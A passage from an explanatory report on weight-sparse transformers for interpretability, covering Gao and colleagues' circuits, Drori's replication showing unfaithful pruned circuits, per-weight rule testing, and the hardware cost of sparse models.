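| Change from the optimiser | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| After the change | 0.91 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.02 |
| After the cut | 0.91 | 0 | −0.05 | 0 |

The third connection has replaced the second. The optimiser computes a change for every weight, including those at zero, so a removed connection can return. But the cut resets its weight to zero each time, so the weight has to grow larger than one of the kept weights in a single step.

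In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Training begins with a fully dense network and reduces the number of nonzero weights at a constant rate, a process called annealing. This takes the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. Sparser networks need a higher learning rate (the size of each step), so Gao and colleagues multiplied the usual rate by 1/√L0, where L0 measures how many weights are nonzero. A hundredfold cut in nonzero weights therefore raises the rate tenfold. Without this adjustment, annealing brought no benefit. They also found a bug that made some matrices go from dense to sparse almost at once in the middle of training, but they left it in because fixing it made the models very slightly worse.

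The models' activations are also mildly sparse. Wherever a layer reads, computes or writes, the model keeps only the largest quarter of the activations and sets the rest to zero. This applies to what layers read from and write to the residual stream, but not to the stream itself.

One part of the model is deliberately dense. It is a table with an entry for every pair of tokens in the 2,048-token vocabulary, about 4.2 million in all, and it adjusts the prediction based only on the most recent token. The table is easy to read because it only records which token tends to follow which. With it, the sparse weights don't need to store those frequencies.

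### Cutting the model down to one task

In one of the 20 test tasks, the code defines a variable as either a set or a string, and the model must later choose between ".add" and "+=" after the variable's name. In another, the model predicts from a file's name whether the program will read the file or write to it.

To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues gave every node a switch. The switch is a number between −1 and 1, and the node is on if the number is above zero. A node that is off stays frozen at its average activation over the training data. They then trained the switches, leaving the model's weights alone, to make this sum as small as possible:

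task loss + c × number of nodes switched on

Here c is the penalty for keeping one more node. An on-off switch has no usable slope for training, so the procedure uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. The same switches apply to every prompt and every token, so the circuit cannot change between examples. Finally, the researchers adjusted the number of nodes until the task loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. For each pair of model and task, they ran this search 256 times with different settings.

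The pruned models often assigned far too much or too little probability to their answers, so Gao and colleagues also fitted a scale and a shift to the final scores. They say it is unclear whether this is principled in general.

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with about the same loss on ordinary Python. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given task loss. When the researchers reversed the test and froze only the circuit's nodes, performance collapsed. So the circuits were both sufficient and necessary for the tasks, at least under mean ablation.

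The 200-neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B are consistent with the 16-fold gap, because Arora and colleagues counted neurons and Gao and colleagues counted individual connections. Each of those 200 neurons reads from and writes to nearly every channel of the residual stream, so a circuit with few neurons in a dense model can still have many connections.

### The circuit that closes strings

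In Python, a string has to end with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In this task, the model reads text containing a bracket followed by a single or double quotation mark, treats the pair as one token, and has to pick the matching close. Gao and colleagues drew the whole circuit, which has 12 nodes and nine edges. It works much like the toy model that closes brackets.

Two neurons in the first layer process the opening token. One outputs a positive number for either kind of quotation mark, marking where a string opens. The other outputs a positive number for a double quotation mark and a negative number for a single one, distinguishing the two.

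An attention head near the end of the network uses two neurons to choose the closing quotation mark. In a full attention head, each token has a key and a value, and its score is its key multiplied by the last token's query. In this circuit, the key comes from the neuron that detects any quotation mark, and the value comes from the neuron that tells the kinds apart. The last token therefore attends to the opening mark, not the words in between, and copies its value. The sign of that value determines which mark closes the string.

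A query normally depends on the text, but this one seems to be constant. To check, Gao and colleagues fixed it at one value across all the training data, which raised the loss by 0.000026 per token. Setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147, nearly six times as much.

The researchers also looked at what the nodes do outside the task. On ordinary Python, one of the attention head's output nodes is consistently positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. They picked this node as a good example, though, and some other nodes in the circuit respond to more than one thing.

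### The circuit that counts brackets

In another task, the model must predict whether a list ends with "]" or "]]", which depends on whether the list sits inside another list. The circuit has three steps. First, the token "[" writes to three channels of the stream, which act as bracket detectors. Next, an attention head combines these into a single value and averages it over all the text so far, because its near-zero query and constant keys give every token the same share of attention. It writes this average to a channel that represents nesting depth. Finally, a second attention head uses the depth as its query. By default this head attends to nothing useful, but when the depth is large enough, its attention shifts and it pushes the prediction towards "]]".

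An average is a strange way to count, and someone who has understood the circuit can work out where it will go wrong. Suppose the detector reads 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the second head switches over at 0.15 (these numbers are made up):

| Text | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | ] (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | ]] (right) |
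| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | ] (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray "[" | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | ]] (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues tested both kinds of misleading input on the real model, and both caused errors. When a code comment contained a stray bracket, the model closed a flat list with two brackets. It closed a very long nested list with only one, and its errors tracked the shrinking value of the depth channel. The researchers tested the long lists on the whole model rather than the pruned one, and these lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

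This is better evidence than a low task loss, because pruning didn't use these inputs. The stray bracket and the close match between the errors and one channel's value are harder to guess than a small model losing count in a long list, which anyone might have expected.

The tidy account took some manual work. A later attention layer also writes to the depth channel, in a pattern close to the earlier layer's. After checking that the two contributions were near duplicates, Gao and colleagues removed the later one and scaled up the earlier one to compensate. Replacing the later contribution with a multiple of the earlier one raised the loss by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 for zeroing it. They warn that rescaling like this can hide superposition if used freely.

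### Reading a circuit without a task

Pruning requires a task that someone has thought of in advance. A researcher checking a model for something dangerous would rather start from any part of the network and follow its connections, without knowing what to look for. To see how realistic this is, Gao and colleagues counted all the edges connecting a circuit's main components to the rest of the model, including those the circuit doesn't use.

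| Circuit | Edges in the explanation | All edges around its main components | Their view of tracing it without task data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing strings | 9 | 41 | Optimistic |
| Counting brackets | 4, in a simplified drawing | 283 | Likely difficult |
| Tracking a variable's type | Not counted | 100 | Possibly difficult |

The string-closing neurons have 41 edges, 32 of which play no part in closing strings on this task. One person could examine them all in an afternoon. For bracket counting, the 283 edges are only those around six channels. The simplified account also omits 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 edges, bringing the total to 1,500.

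The third circuit tracks whether a variable named "current" is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it. When the name appears again later, a second head uses it to find that place and fetch the type. Gao and colleagues think the model works this way but describe their account as only partial.

Gao and colleagues chose these three tasks because the circuits looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Commenting on their forum post announcing the paper, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that the circuitry for a model's high-level goals and principles presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues concede that even on optimistic assumptions, their method would produce enormous circuits for complex behaviour, and that people might need AI systems to understand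 them. They hope to fully interpret one model at about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which is a more modest goal than interpreting a frontier model. They think this could help towards a general theory of how such systems think.

### What sparsity, width and longer training do

Gao and colleagues place each model on a chart by its loss on ordinary Python, which stands for capability, and the average size of its circuits, which stands for interpretability. The frontier is the set of models that no other model beats on both. Changing the recipe moves a model around this chart in different ways:

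| Change | Loss | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights in a model of the same size | Worse | Smaller |
| A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights | Better | Smaller |
| More training tokens | Better | Usually larger |

Making a model sparser trades capability for interpretability, while making it wider improves the tradeoff. This is partly because a wider model has more places to put the same number of nonzero weights. Recording which weights are nonzero takes a number of bits roughly proportional to L0 × log N, where L0 is the number of nonzero weights and N is the total number of weights. Going from 100 million positions to a billion adds log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits per nonzero weight, and that freedom can allow better connections. Each neuron also has fewer nonzero weights, because the same number is spread over more neurons.

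Training a weight-sparse model on more text improves its loss, as it does for an ordinary model, but generally makes its circuits bigger. Gao and colleagues do not explain why. Perhaps a better-trained model uses each of its few weights for more purposes. Of these three changes, only increasing the width improved both loss and circuit size, but it requires more compute, and these models already need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense ones.

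Activation sparsity has a sweet spot. Some of it improves the frontier, but too much makes it worse again.

Circuit size is only one measure of legibility, and sparsity does not improve every measure. Gao and colleagues tried replacing every activation in a circuit with one of two values, to test whether each could be understood as simply "on" or "off". This worked for many tasks. The results were noisy, but models with more nonzero weights tended to do better on this test. One node in the bracket-counting circuit fails the test but can still be understood, because it takes three meaningful values, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

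Gao and colleagues could not keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they list this as an open problem.

### A replication that doubts the circuits

All the circuit sizes above depend on pruning, which might find circuits that the model doesn't use. Jacob Drori, then in Anthropic's fellowship programme, argued that it does in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (February 2026). He copied the training method of Gao and colleagues almost exactly, and trained three sparse models and one dense model, each with two layers, on a collection of simple stories.

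Much of the original result held up. On two of Drori's three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at a given loss. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable. In one important change from the original method, Drori set the nodes outside the circuit to zero instead of to their average, because this usually gave much smaller circuits.

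Drori then tried pruning on a nonsense task that the model had no reason to have learned. In the ordinary task, the model reads something like "when leo ran to the beach," and has to continue with "he" or "she". In the nonsense version, the right continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got the nonsense right more than 95% of the time. The ordinary task took about 10 nodes. Drori found it somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needs a larger circuit, but 30 nodes is still very few.

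Suppose, for example, that after a woman's name one neuron adds 3 to the score for "when" and another subtracts 3, for unrelated reasons. In the whole model they cancel, and the model has no tendency to write "when". If pruning keeps the first neuron and switches off the second, the circuit gives "when" a high probability. The neurons and their weights come from the original model, but the behaviour appears only after pruning. With thousands of nodes to choose from, pruning can exploit many such cancellations.

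The same thing showed up in circuits for sensible tasks. In the whole model, one attention head attends from the last word back to the name, as expected for choosing a pronoun. In the pruned circuit, that head spreads its attention evenly over the whole text. It still works because the only values left are large at names and tiny elsewhere, so an even average picks up little except the name. Someone who read the circuit would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't attend specifically to the name.

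Pruning also changed what some individual nodes represent. One node has negative values on women's names in a pruned circuit, but positive values on men's names in the whole model. Another distinguishes questions from statements after pruning, but in the whole model its value at the end of a sentence doesn't indicate whether the sentence was a question.

Drori's last experiment tested whether circuits behave like the model on slightly different text. The task uses sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", and all the examples for pruning had one male and one female name. A circuit can therefore choose the right pronoun either by matching the gender of the first name, which is the correct rule, or by taking the opposite gender to the second name. The whole model got 89% right on such sentences and 81% right when both names had the same gender, so it must mostly follow the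 correct rule. Drori pruned this one model 100 times with the same settings, changing only the random start and the order of the examples, and 77 of the runs reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of those 77 circuits got nearly everything wrong when the two names shared a gender, so they were choosing the pronoun from the second name.

### How far the criticism reaches

The experiments show that the pruning algorithm is flawed, but Drori thinks they provide little evidence about whether training with sparse weights is a good idea. He also suspects that mean ablation would have given more faithful but larger circuits, with about 100 nodes for choosing a pronoun. Gao and colleagues did use mean ablation, so the nonsense result does not directly apply to their circuits.

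Drori noticed that pruning shrinks the activations in the stream. A final step called layer normalisation, which rescales the stream to a standard size, then magnifies whatever is left. As a result, a circuit that contributes only slightly to the right answer can look decisive. When he held the rescaling at its original values, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. The scale and shift that Gao and colleagues fit to the final scores could make a weak circuit look stronger in a similar way.

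Gao and colleagues' best defence is the bracket-counting circuit, where their explanation predicted errors that the whole model then made. Such predictions are hard to get right from a circuit that the model doesn't use. Drori's test with two names of the same gender requires the same kind of evidence, which seems a fairer standard than circuit size for later work. But Gao and colleagues predicted errors for a hand-picked circuit, while the 16-fold figure is an average over 20 tasks, and nobody knows how many of those tasks' circuits would pass such a test. Drori suggests repeating the comparison of sparse and dense models once someone has a pruning method that finds faithful circuits.

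The replies to Drori's post mostly agreed with him. One commenter called the nodes that change their behaviour a very crisp demonstration, but was surprised that zero ablation gave smaller circuits, because their own experiments had generally shown the opposite. Another compared the method to searching through randomly shaped pieces of metal until one works as a screw, which would not prove that a screw's shape is uninformative. That commenter backed down after Drori distinguished the method from earlier work, which had found working sub-networks in untrained networks with random weights.

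The most practical reply, from someone who had seen similar effects in other work on decomposing networks, was to let an adversary choose which nodes outside the circuit to switch off, rather than switching them all off. The adversary picks whatever combination makes the circuit perform worst. In the example with two neurons that cancel, it would leave the second one on, and the false circuit would fail. The commenter recommended making the adversary choose one combination for a whole batch of text, since otherwise it could exploit noise and break even faithful circuits.

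Freezing the normalisation didn't solve the problem. It made circuits generalise better to names of the same gender in one of Drori's sparse models but worse in a smaller one, which he found surprising.

### Testing one weight at a time

In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested sparse models without pruning them. They removed a single weight and left the rest of the model running, which avoids the risk that the effects of many missing nodes cancel out. They used a broad sample of text instead of one task. An AI system wrote rules for when the weight matters, and a rule had to score at least 0.75 to pass.

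The study used two sparse models, one from Gao and colleagues and one from Drori, with Drori's dense model and Pythia-70m, a small public language model, as dense controls. A rule can score well by luck if the AI gets 100 attempts and only the best one counts, so each rule was tested on increasingly difficult samples: the text it came from, one fresh sample, and finally ten more samples on which its average score had to be reliably above the threshold.

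| Model | Same text | One fresh sample | Ten fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

All the scores fall as the test gets harder, but the dense models' scores fall much further. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim explain this by considering a rule that fires at random. If it fires on a fraction p of all positions, its score is about p, and since rules may cover at most half of the text, a random rule cannot average more than 0.5. By chance, such a rule can score above 0.75 on one sample, but its score drops again on fresh text. They estimate that real differences between weights account for 85 to 90% of the spread in scores within a sparse model. The figure for Pythia-70m is 47%, so about half of the spread there comes from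 which text they happened to test on.

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a version of the study for ICML 2026, gives higher rates of 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones. These rates match the column for one fresh sample, and the stricter test more than halves the best figure.

The rates also depend on which AI system writes the rules. They differed by up to about 30 percentage points across four systems, and stronger systems found more rules that passed. The four models ranked in the same order whichever system wrote the rules, so the ranking is much more reliable than any single percentage. Better AI systems might well find explanations for more of the weights.

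Part of the gap may arise because single weights have larger effects in the sparse models, and small effects are harder to tell from noise. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models pass the strict test. Dense models have hardly any weights with effects that large, since they spread their computation over many more weights. But the sparse models are also ahead among weights with effects of similar size, so effect size cannot be the whole explanation.

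Looking at single weights can show more than looking at neurons. One neuron in Drori's sparse model fires on verbs of speech such as "whispered" and "announced". It has 86 nonzero input weights, of which only 20 had effects large enough to study. Six of them activate the neuron at speech verbs. Three suppress it at verbs of thought such as "believed", and one suppresses it at "would" and "could". Seven respond to punctuation, and the last three to particular words or phrases, such as "as". So the neuron separates speech from thought through both activation and suppression, which its activation alone doesn't reveal. Some of these rules are weak, however, and the one for "would" and "could" scores only 0.27.

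The rules also miss some weights that a person could interpret, so in that respect the figures are too low. One weight in the string-closing circuit lowers the chance of a closing quotation mark while a string is still open. When a rule could look only at the current token, the AI system's best attempt scored −0.98, since a single quotation mark does not show whether it opens or closes a string. Letting rules look back over eight tokens raised the score to 0.83. Most of the rules that passed test only one token or its neighbours, and a weight whose role depends on the meaning of a sentence would count as uninterpretable, even if a person could describe it easily.

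Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also claim that the great majority of all weights in these sparse models have an explanation. This is true, but it depends on counting the zero weights as explained. If 99% of the weights are zero and 15% of the rest have a rule, then 99.15% have an explanation, and almost all of those explanations are that the weight does nothing. About 85% of the nonzero weights in the model from Gao and colleagues still have no short rule that holds reliably on new text.

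## The computing cost of weight sparsity

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. They doubt that anyone will train a frontier model this way. Leo Gao told MIT Technology Review that the sparse model was at most as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model, according to *OpenAI öffnet die Black Box*, t3n's German version of the magazine's article. The blogger mishka_discord (2025) quotes the magazine as calling the model "far slower than any LLM on the market".

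Nobody had compared the sparse model with GPT-1 directly when Gao said this, and a fair test would be hard to design because GPT-1 was trained on books and the sparse models on Python. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim measured one sparse model's loss on several kinds of text and found 2.34 on ordinary Python, 3.70 on simple English stories and 4.50 on French Wikipedia. At these losses, the model typically assigns the correct next token a probability of about 10%, 2.5% and 1%, respectively.

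### Two factors in the multiplier

If both models train on the same number of tokens, the compute multiplier is roughly the product of two ratios:

multiplier = (nonzero weights in the sparse model ÷ weights in the dense model) × (cost of a useful multiplication in the sparse model ÷ its cost in the dense model)

If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the chip multiplies by all the zeros anyway, each useful multiplication takes 1,000 times as much computation as in a dense model. A sparse model that needs 1,000 times the computation of a dense model with equal performance therefore has as many nonzero weights as the dense model. One that needs only 100 times the computation has a tenth as many, so each nonzero weight replaces ten dense ones on average. That is plausible, because training also determines which weights are nonzero.

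So a sparse model may lose little or no capability per nonzero weight, but it does lose capability per position in the matrix. With a billion positions, it has only a million numbers to adjust, while a dense model has a billion. This calculation is rough because the range of 100 to 1,000 is a round estimate, but it suggests that most of the extra computation is multiplication by zero.

### What an H100 does with a sparse matrix

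The H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, has two main kinds of arithmetic unit. Its Tensor Cores multiply whole blocks of numbers, at about 989 trillion operations per second (TFLOPs) in half precision. The rest of the chip, mostly general-purpose units called CUDA cores, reaches about 60 TFLOPs.

Tensor Cores are fast because their work is regular. The chip copies a contiguous tile of the matrix from its main memory to a small, fast memory beside the cores, which then multiply blocks of up to 128 by 256 numbers. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a block of that size has about 33 nonzero weights out of 32,768, so only about 1 of the 989 TFLOPs goes to multiplying nonzero weights.

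CUDA cores don't need tiles, so a program for them (a kernel) can skip the zeros. At their full rated speed they would do 60 TFLOPs of useful work, 60 times as much as the Tensor Cores do at a density of 0.1%. The Tensor Cores' useful work is 989 TFLOPs × density, so the two would break even at a density of about 6%. But Gao and colleagues found that CUDA kernels were faster only below 1%. At 1%, the Tensor Cores do about 10 TFLOPs of useful work, so the sparse kernel must have been running at about a sixth of the CUDA cores' rated speed.

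The rated speed applies only when the numbers are already beside the cores. A sparse kernel has to look up the position of each nonzero weight, fetch the matching activations from scattered addresses and add the results at other scattered addresses. If every operation needed one new two-byte number from main memory, 60 TFLOPs would require 120 terabytes per second, but the H100's main memory supplies about 3.4. Dense kernels avoid this limit by reusing each tile many times once it is on the chip. Sparse kernels reuse data much less, so the cores spend most of their time waiting for it.

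The H100 also has a shortcut for Tensor Cores, called 2:4 sparsity. If at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, the chip can skip half the multiplications. When only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, nearly every group of four qualifies, but the speedup still cannot exceed twofold. Gao and colleagues generally got a smaller speedup, and the shortcut helped most when 1% to 50% of the weights were nonzero.

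Here is what each option would mean for running a finished model with one nonzero weight in 1,000:

| How the chip does it | Useful TFLOPs | Multiplier if nonzero weights equal the dense model's weights | Multiplier if a tenth as many are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor Cores, multiplying every zero | 1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Tensor Cores with the 2:4 shortcut, at best | 2 | 500 | 50 |
| CUDA cores at a sixth of their rated speed | 10 | 100 | 10 |
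| CUDA cores at their full rated speed | 60 | 16 | 1.6 |

The third row assumes that sparse kernels are as efficient at 0.1% density as they seem to be at 1%, which may be optimistic.

### Why training is harder to speed up than inference

Training includes several dense steps that add no extra time today, because the chip already does the full dense multiplication. With sparse kernels, these steps would limit the speedup.

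Computing the gradient limits how much weight sparsity can speed up training. For each weight matrix, a training step does three large multiplications that take about the same time: one computes the layer's output, one passes the error back to earlier layers, and one works out how each weight should change. Only the first two use the sparse matrix. The third multiplies activations by errors and produces a number for every position, including those whose weight is zero. If sparse kernels made the first two ten times faster, the step would take 0.1 + 0.1 + 1 = 1.2 units of time instead of 3, a speedup of 2.5. Even if the first two took no time, the speedup would be only 3.

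The training method uses very few of these numbers, but which ones it will use isn't known in advance, because any absent connection might return. Gao and colleagues think they could approximate the selection or spread the work over many steps.

The optimiser, AdamW, also keeps two running averages for every position. With a billion positions and four bytes per number, the weights and averages take up 12 gigabytes, while the million nonzero weights would take 4 megabytes plus a record of their positions. Gao and colleagues tried keeping averages for only the most important positions, but training was noticeably worse unless they kept a great many. Simpler optimisers such as plain gradient descent don't need the averages, though they may train the model less well.

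Annealing also limits how much compute sparse hardware could save. The network becomes sparse gradually over the first half of training, so its average density is about 50% in that half and about 25% over the whole run. A perfect sparse chip, which did no computation on zeros, could therefore reduce training compute by at most a factor of four. For the largest and sparsest models, which anneal over 80% of training, the limit is a factor of 2.5. Gao and colleagues tried removing most of the weights in the first few steps instead, and the final loss was similar. If the circuits are as small with that schedule, this limit might disappear.

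They think all these problems can be solved, but the fixes would have meant restructuring their code in ways that slowed down experiments, so they did not make them. They doubt they can make the models much larger without these fixes.

### Dead neurons and slower operations

A dead neuron never fires, or fires so rarely that it contributes nothing, but the chip still multiplies by its weights. Gao and colleagues say their method leaves many neurons dead. To limit this, they kept at least four nonzero weights for every neuron and attention channel. The rule made the loss worse, and they are unsure whether they would use it again. It may also keep alive some neurons that would otherwise have died, which would make a random sample of neurons look harder to interpret.

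Gao and colleagues don't say how many neurons die, but Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, counted dead neurons in small language models with sparse activations and dense weights. In the sparsest models, with eight active neurons per layer, 3.5% were dead when each layer had 8,192 neurons, and 22.9% when it had 16,384. Doubling the width added only about 60% more working neurons, even though Korznikov and colleagues restarted inactive neurons with random weights every 1,000 steps, which is close to the remedy Gao and colleagues hope will help. Weight-sparse models may behave differently, but they also depend on extra width to stay capable.

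Choosing which values to keep takes time too. PyTorch, the software that Gao and colleagues used, finds the largest values by sorting, which is slow. Searching for the right cutoff instead was much faster. An approximate method can be faster still, but one they tried early on divided each matrix into groups that happened to line up with its rows. This imposed an unintended pattern on the weights and made training worse.

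### Whether the gap can close

Gao and colleagues argue that, even on a chip designed for sparse models, it is "impossible for weight-sparse models as understood here to catch up" with dense models in kernel efficiency. In a dense multiplier, a tile of weights moves as a block, and numbers pass between neighbouring circuits. In a sparse matrix, any weight may need to reach any circuit, which takes extra wiring and chip area. Moving larger tiles wouldn't help, because most of the memory traffic would then be zeros.

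The wiring argument seems right about the efficiency of a single useful multiplication, but the multiplier also depends on how many nonzero weights the model needs. If a purpose-built chip did sparse multiplications at a tenth of the efficiency of dense ones, a sparse model with as many nonzero weights as its dense counterpart would have a multiplier of 10. With a tenth as many, the multiplier would be 1, which the argument doesn't rule out.

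Pruning, which removes weights from a model so that it takes less computing, provides some evidence on how many weights a model needs. Cerebras' *Creating Sparse GPT-3 Models with Iterative Pruning* reports that large language models can lose a high share of their weights and stay about as accurate as dense ones. Cerebras makes AI chips and has an interest in the result. The paper describes training extremely sparse models directly as something for the future. Results like these show that many weights in a dense model are dispensable, but not that a model can do without 999 in every 1,000. Pruning for efficiency also gives no reason to expect readable circuits.

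There is also little direct evidence about how the loss of weight-sparse language models changes with scale. Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula to all 35 of their models, seven of which had no limit on active neurons, and found that a model limited to eight active neurons must be about 2.3 times as wide as one limited to 64 to reach the same loss. That is a small increase, but those models still have dense weight matrices, so they avoid the hardware problem.

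Cerebras claimed in *Harnessing the Power of Sparsity for Large GPT AI Models* (2022) that its CS-2 system could already exploit sparsity and that only the algorithms were missing. If so, Gao and colleagues may have supplied some of those algorithms. But Cerebras sells the CS-2, and its claim is little evidence of how well the system would handle their training method.

More recent work has mostly tried to get more out of ordinary GPUs. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) notes that the official sparse kernels are often slower than dense ones, even though they do far less arithmetic in theory. Its new kernels make models with billions of parameters up to 20.5% faster to run and 21.9% faster to train. But they mainly exploit zeros in the activations rather than in the weights, and these speedups are small compared with a hundredfold increase in computation.

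*Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (2026) stores a sparse weight matrix in a compact format that the GPU can unpack for its Tensor Cores, and overlaps the arithmetic with memory transfers. This weakens one part of the earlier argument, that irregular sparsity usually prevents the use of Tensor Cores. But the method is designed for moderately sparse matrices. If only one weight in 1,000 were nonzero, the unpacked blocks would still be almost entirely zeros, and the 2:4 shortcut can skip only half of the multiplications.

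mishka_discord points out that transformers became popular largely because they run efficiently on GPUs. A sparse transformer loses that advantage, so another architecture might suit sparse weights better.

### Bridges to a dense model

Gao and colleagues suggest two ways around the inefficiency: finding training methods that use less compute, and training sparse models to explain an existing dense one. For the second, they kept the dense model fixed and trained the sparse model together with bridges, which translate between the activations of the two models.

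Before every attention part and every MLP there is one bridge, with an encoder f and a decoder g. The encoder multiplies the dense model's residual stream by a matrix and keeps only the largest results, which gives an estimate of the sparse model's stream. The decoder translates back with a single matrix. If hᵈ is the dense stream and hˢ the sparse one, the translation loss at each bridge is

NMSE(f(hᵈ), hˢ) + NMSE(g(hˢ), hᵈ)

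NMSE is the squared error divided by a measure of the target's size, so that large activations don't dominate.

An accurate translation on average can still lose something small that matters a lot, such as which bracket is open. Two further losses therefore check what the translation does to the final prediction:

| Loss | What runs | What it trains |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Both models, compared at every bridge | Encoders, decoders and the sparse model |
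| Dense to sparse | Dense layers up to one bridge, then sparse layers to the end | The encoder and the later sparse layers |
| Sparse to dense | Sparse layers up to one bridge, then dense layers to the end | The earlier sparse layers and the decoder |

In the last two, the mixed model's prediction should match that of the original dense model. KL divergence measures the difference between them. It sums p × ln(p/q) over all possible next tokens, where p is the dense model's probability and q the mixed model's, and is zero when the two agree exactly. If the dense model gives ")" 97% and "]" 3%, and the mixed model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.037. The sparse model also trains on the ordinary next-token prediction loss.

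Ideally, every combination of dense and sparse layers would work. A four-layer model has eight parts, each of which could come from either model, giving 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Gao and colleagues train directly on only the 16 that switch between models once, at one of eight bridges and in one of two directions.

Gao and colleagues coupled small sparse and dense models with four layers, and a researcher can use the coupling to steer the dense model through its sparse partner. They also found that sparse and dense models predict largely the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starts. This is weak evidence that the two kinds of model work alike, since some tokens are hard for any model to predict.

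Bridges let users keep running the efficient dense model, but the sparse model still takes a lot of compute to train. To match everything a frontier model does, the sparse model would need roughly frontier capability, at 100 to 1,000 times the compute of a dense model.

### Narrow domains and sparse experts

Gao and colleagues therefore suggest explaining just part of the dense model's behaviour. A developer could train a bridged sparse model only on text that involves deception, refusal or goal-seeking, and use it in a safety case, the argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. The sparse model could be much smaller because it would not have to copy the dense model's other abilities. But someone has to choose the text, and the explanation would not cover a harmful behaviour that first appears in other text.

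*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) applies weight sparsity to a single family of tasks. The study trains dense and sparse models with both supervised and reinforcement learning, using 5 billion tokens for each supervised run. It compares circuit size and bridges at five levels of sparsity, with three random starts. In the main sparse model, 75% of the weights are zero, a level chosen partly to keep the circuit diagrams readable.

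This is much milder than the sparsity Gao and colleagues used. One weight in four is nonzero, rather than one in 1,000, and each neuron connects to about a quarter of the channels. A chip that multiplies by every zero does only four multiplications for each useful one, so it wastes far less computation, but the network also has much less of the sparsity that made the original circuits small.

Gao and colleagues have also proposed making a mixture-of-experts model weight-sparse, but they have not tested the design. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router picks a few sub-networks (experts) for each token, and the chip can skip the others as whole blocks, which suits Tensor Cores. If one expert in 16 ran on each token, the expert layers would need a sixteenth of the multiplications. Gao and colleagues think the design could also help legibility, because with only part of the network active at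 a time, the model could have more nonzero weights in total before it began to mix unrelated computations.

### Small models as specimens

The extra compute matters less if the aim is to learn general facts about how transformers work. Gao and colleagues want to build a series of interpretable models, up to about GPT-3's level, and study them much as biologists study fruit flies to learn about other animals. If sparse and dense models use the same kinds of circuit, studying the sparse ones would show researchers what to look for in a frontier model. According to t3n, Elisenda Grigsby, a mathematician at Boston College who was not involved in the work, told MIT Technology Review that she was not convinced the technique would work on larger models with harder tasks.

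Others have already started using the small models. OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025* is a public copy of the bracket-counting model, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, has automatically labelled neurons and channels in a released sparse model. That model was trained on a restricted kind of Python, so the Neuronpedia team first had to replace unfamiliar words in ordinary Python code. Otherwise, the examples that activated its neurons made little sense. Neuronpedia also links to Weightpedia, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's reference for the individual weights. Korznikov and colleagues released their 35 models for similar use, with copies saved at every tenth of training.

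The 2026 follow-ups to the weight-sparse models have mostly studied small models or improved the software. Drori's code, released with *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, can use several GPUs and train bridges. He reports that training runs about three times faster in his tests. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim leave larger sparse models to future work.

Training a sparse GPT-3 would be a very large but conceivable project. Cerebras puts the compute used to train GPT-3 at 3.14 × 10²³ operations. With a multiplier of 100, a sparse equivalent would take 3.14 × 10²⁵, or about three months on 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed. With a multiplier of 1,000, finishing in the same time would take 100,000 H100s. Training methods have improved since 2020, so matching GPT-3 would probably take less compute than this, provided the multiplier does not grow with scale.

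Keeping such a model readable may be harder than finding the computing power for it. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. Even if a sparse model needed only a tenth as many nonzero weights, it would have 17.5 billion, hundreds of times more than Gao and colleagues could handle without losing interpretability. Barez and colleagues list scalability among the open problems of mechanistic interpretability as a whole, so the difficulty is not limited to sparse models.

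## Sparse activations and separated modules

Weight-sparse models have nearly all of their connections removed, but two milder constraints leave most of the weights in place. One limits how many neurons fire on each token, and the other groups neurons into modules with few connections between them. Researchers tried both before weight-sparse transformers appeared, and limiting how many neurons fire has reduced performance only slightly in models of up to 50 billion parameters.

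### Neurons that compete

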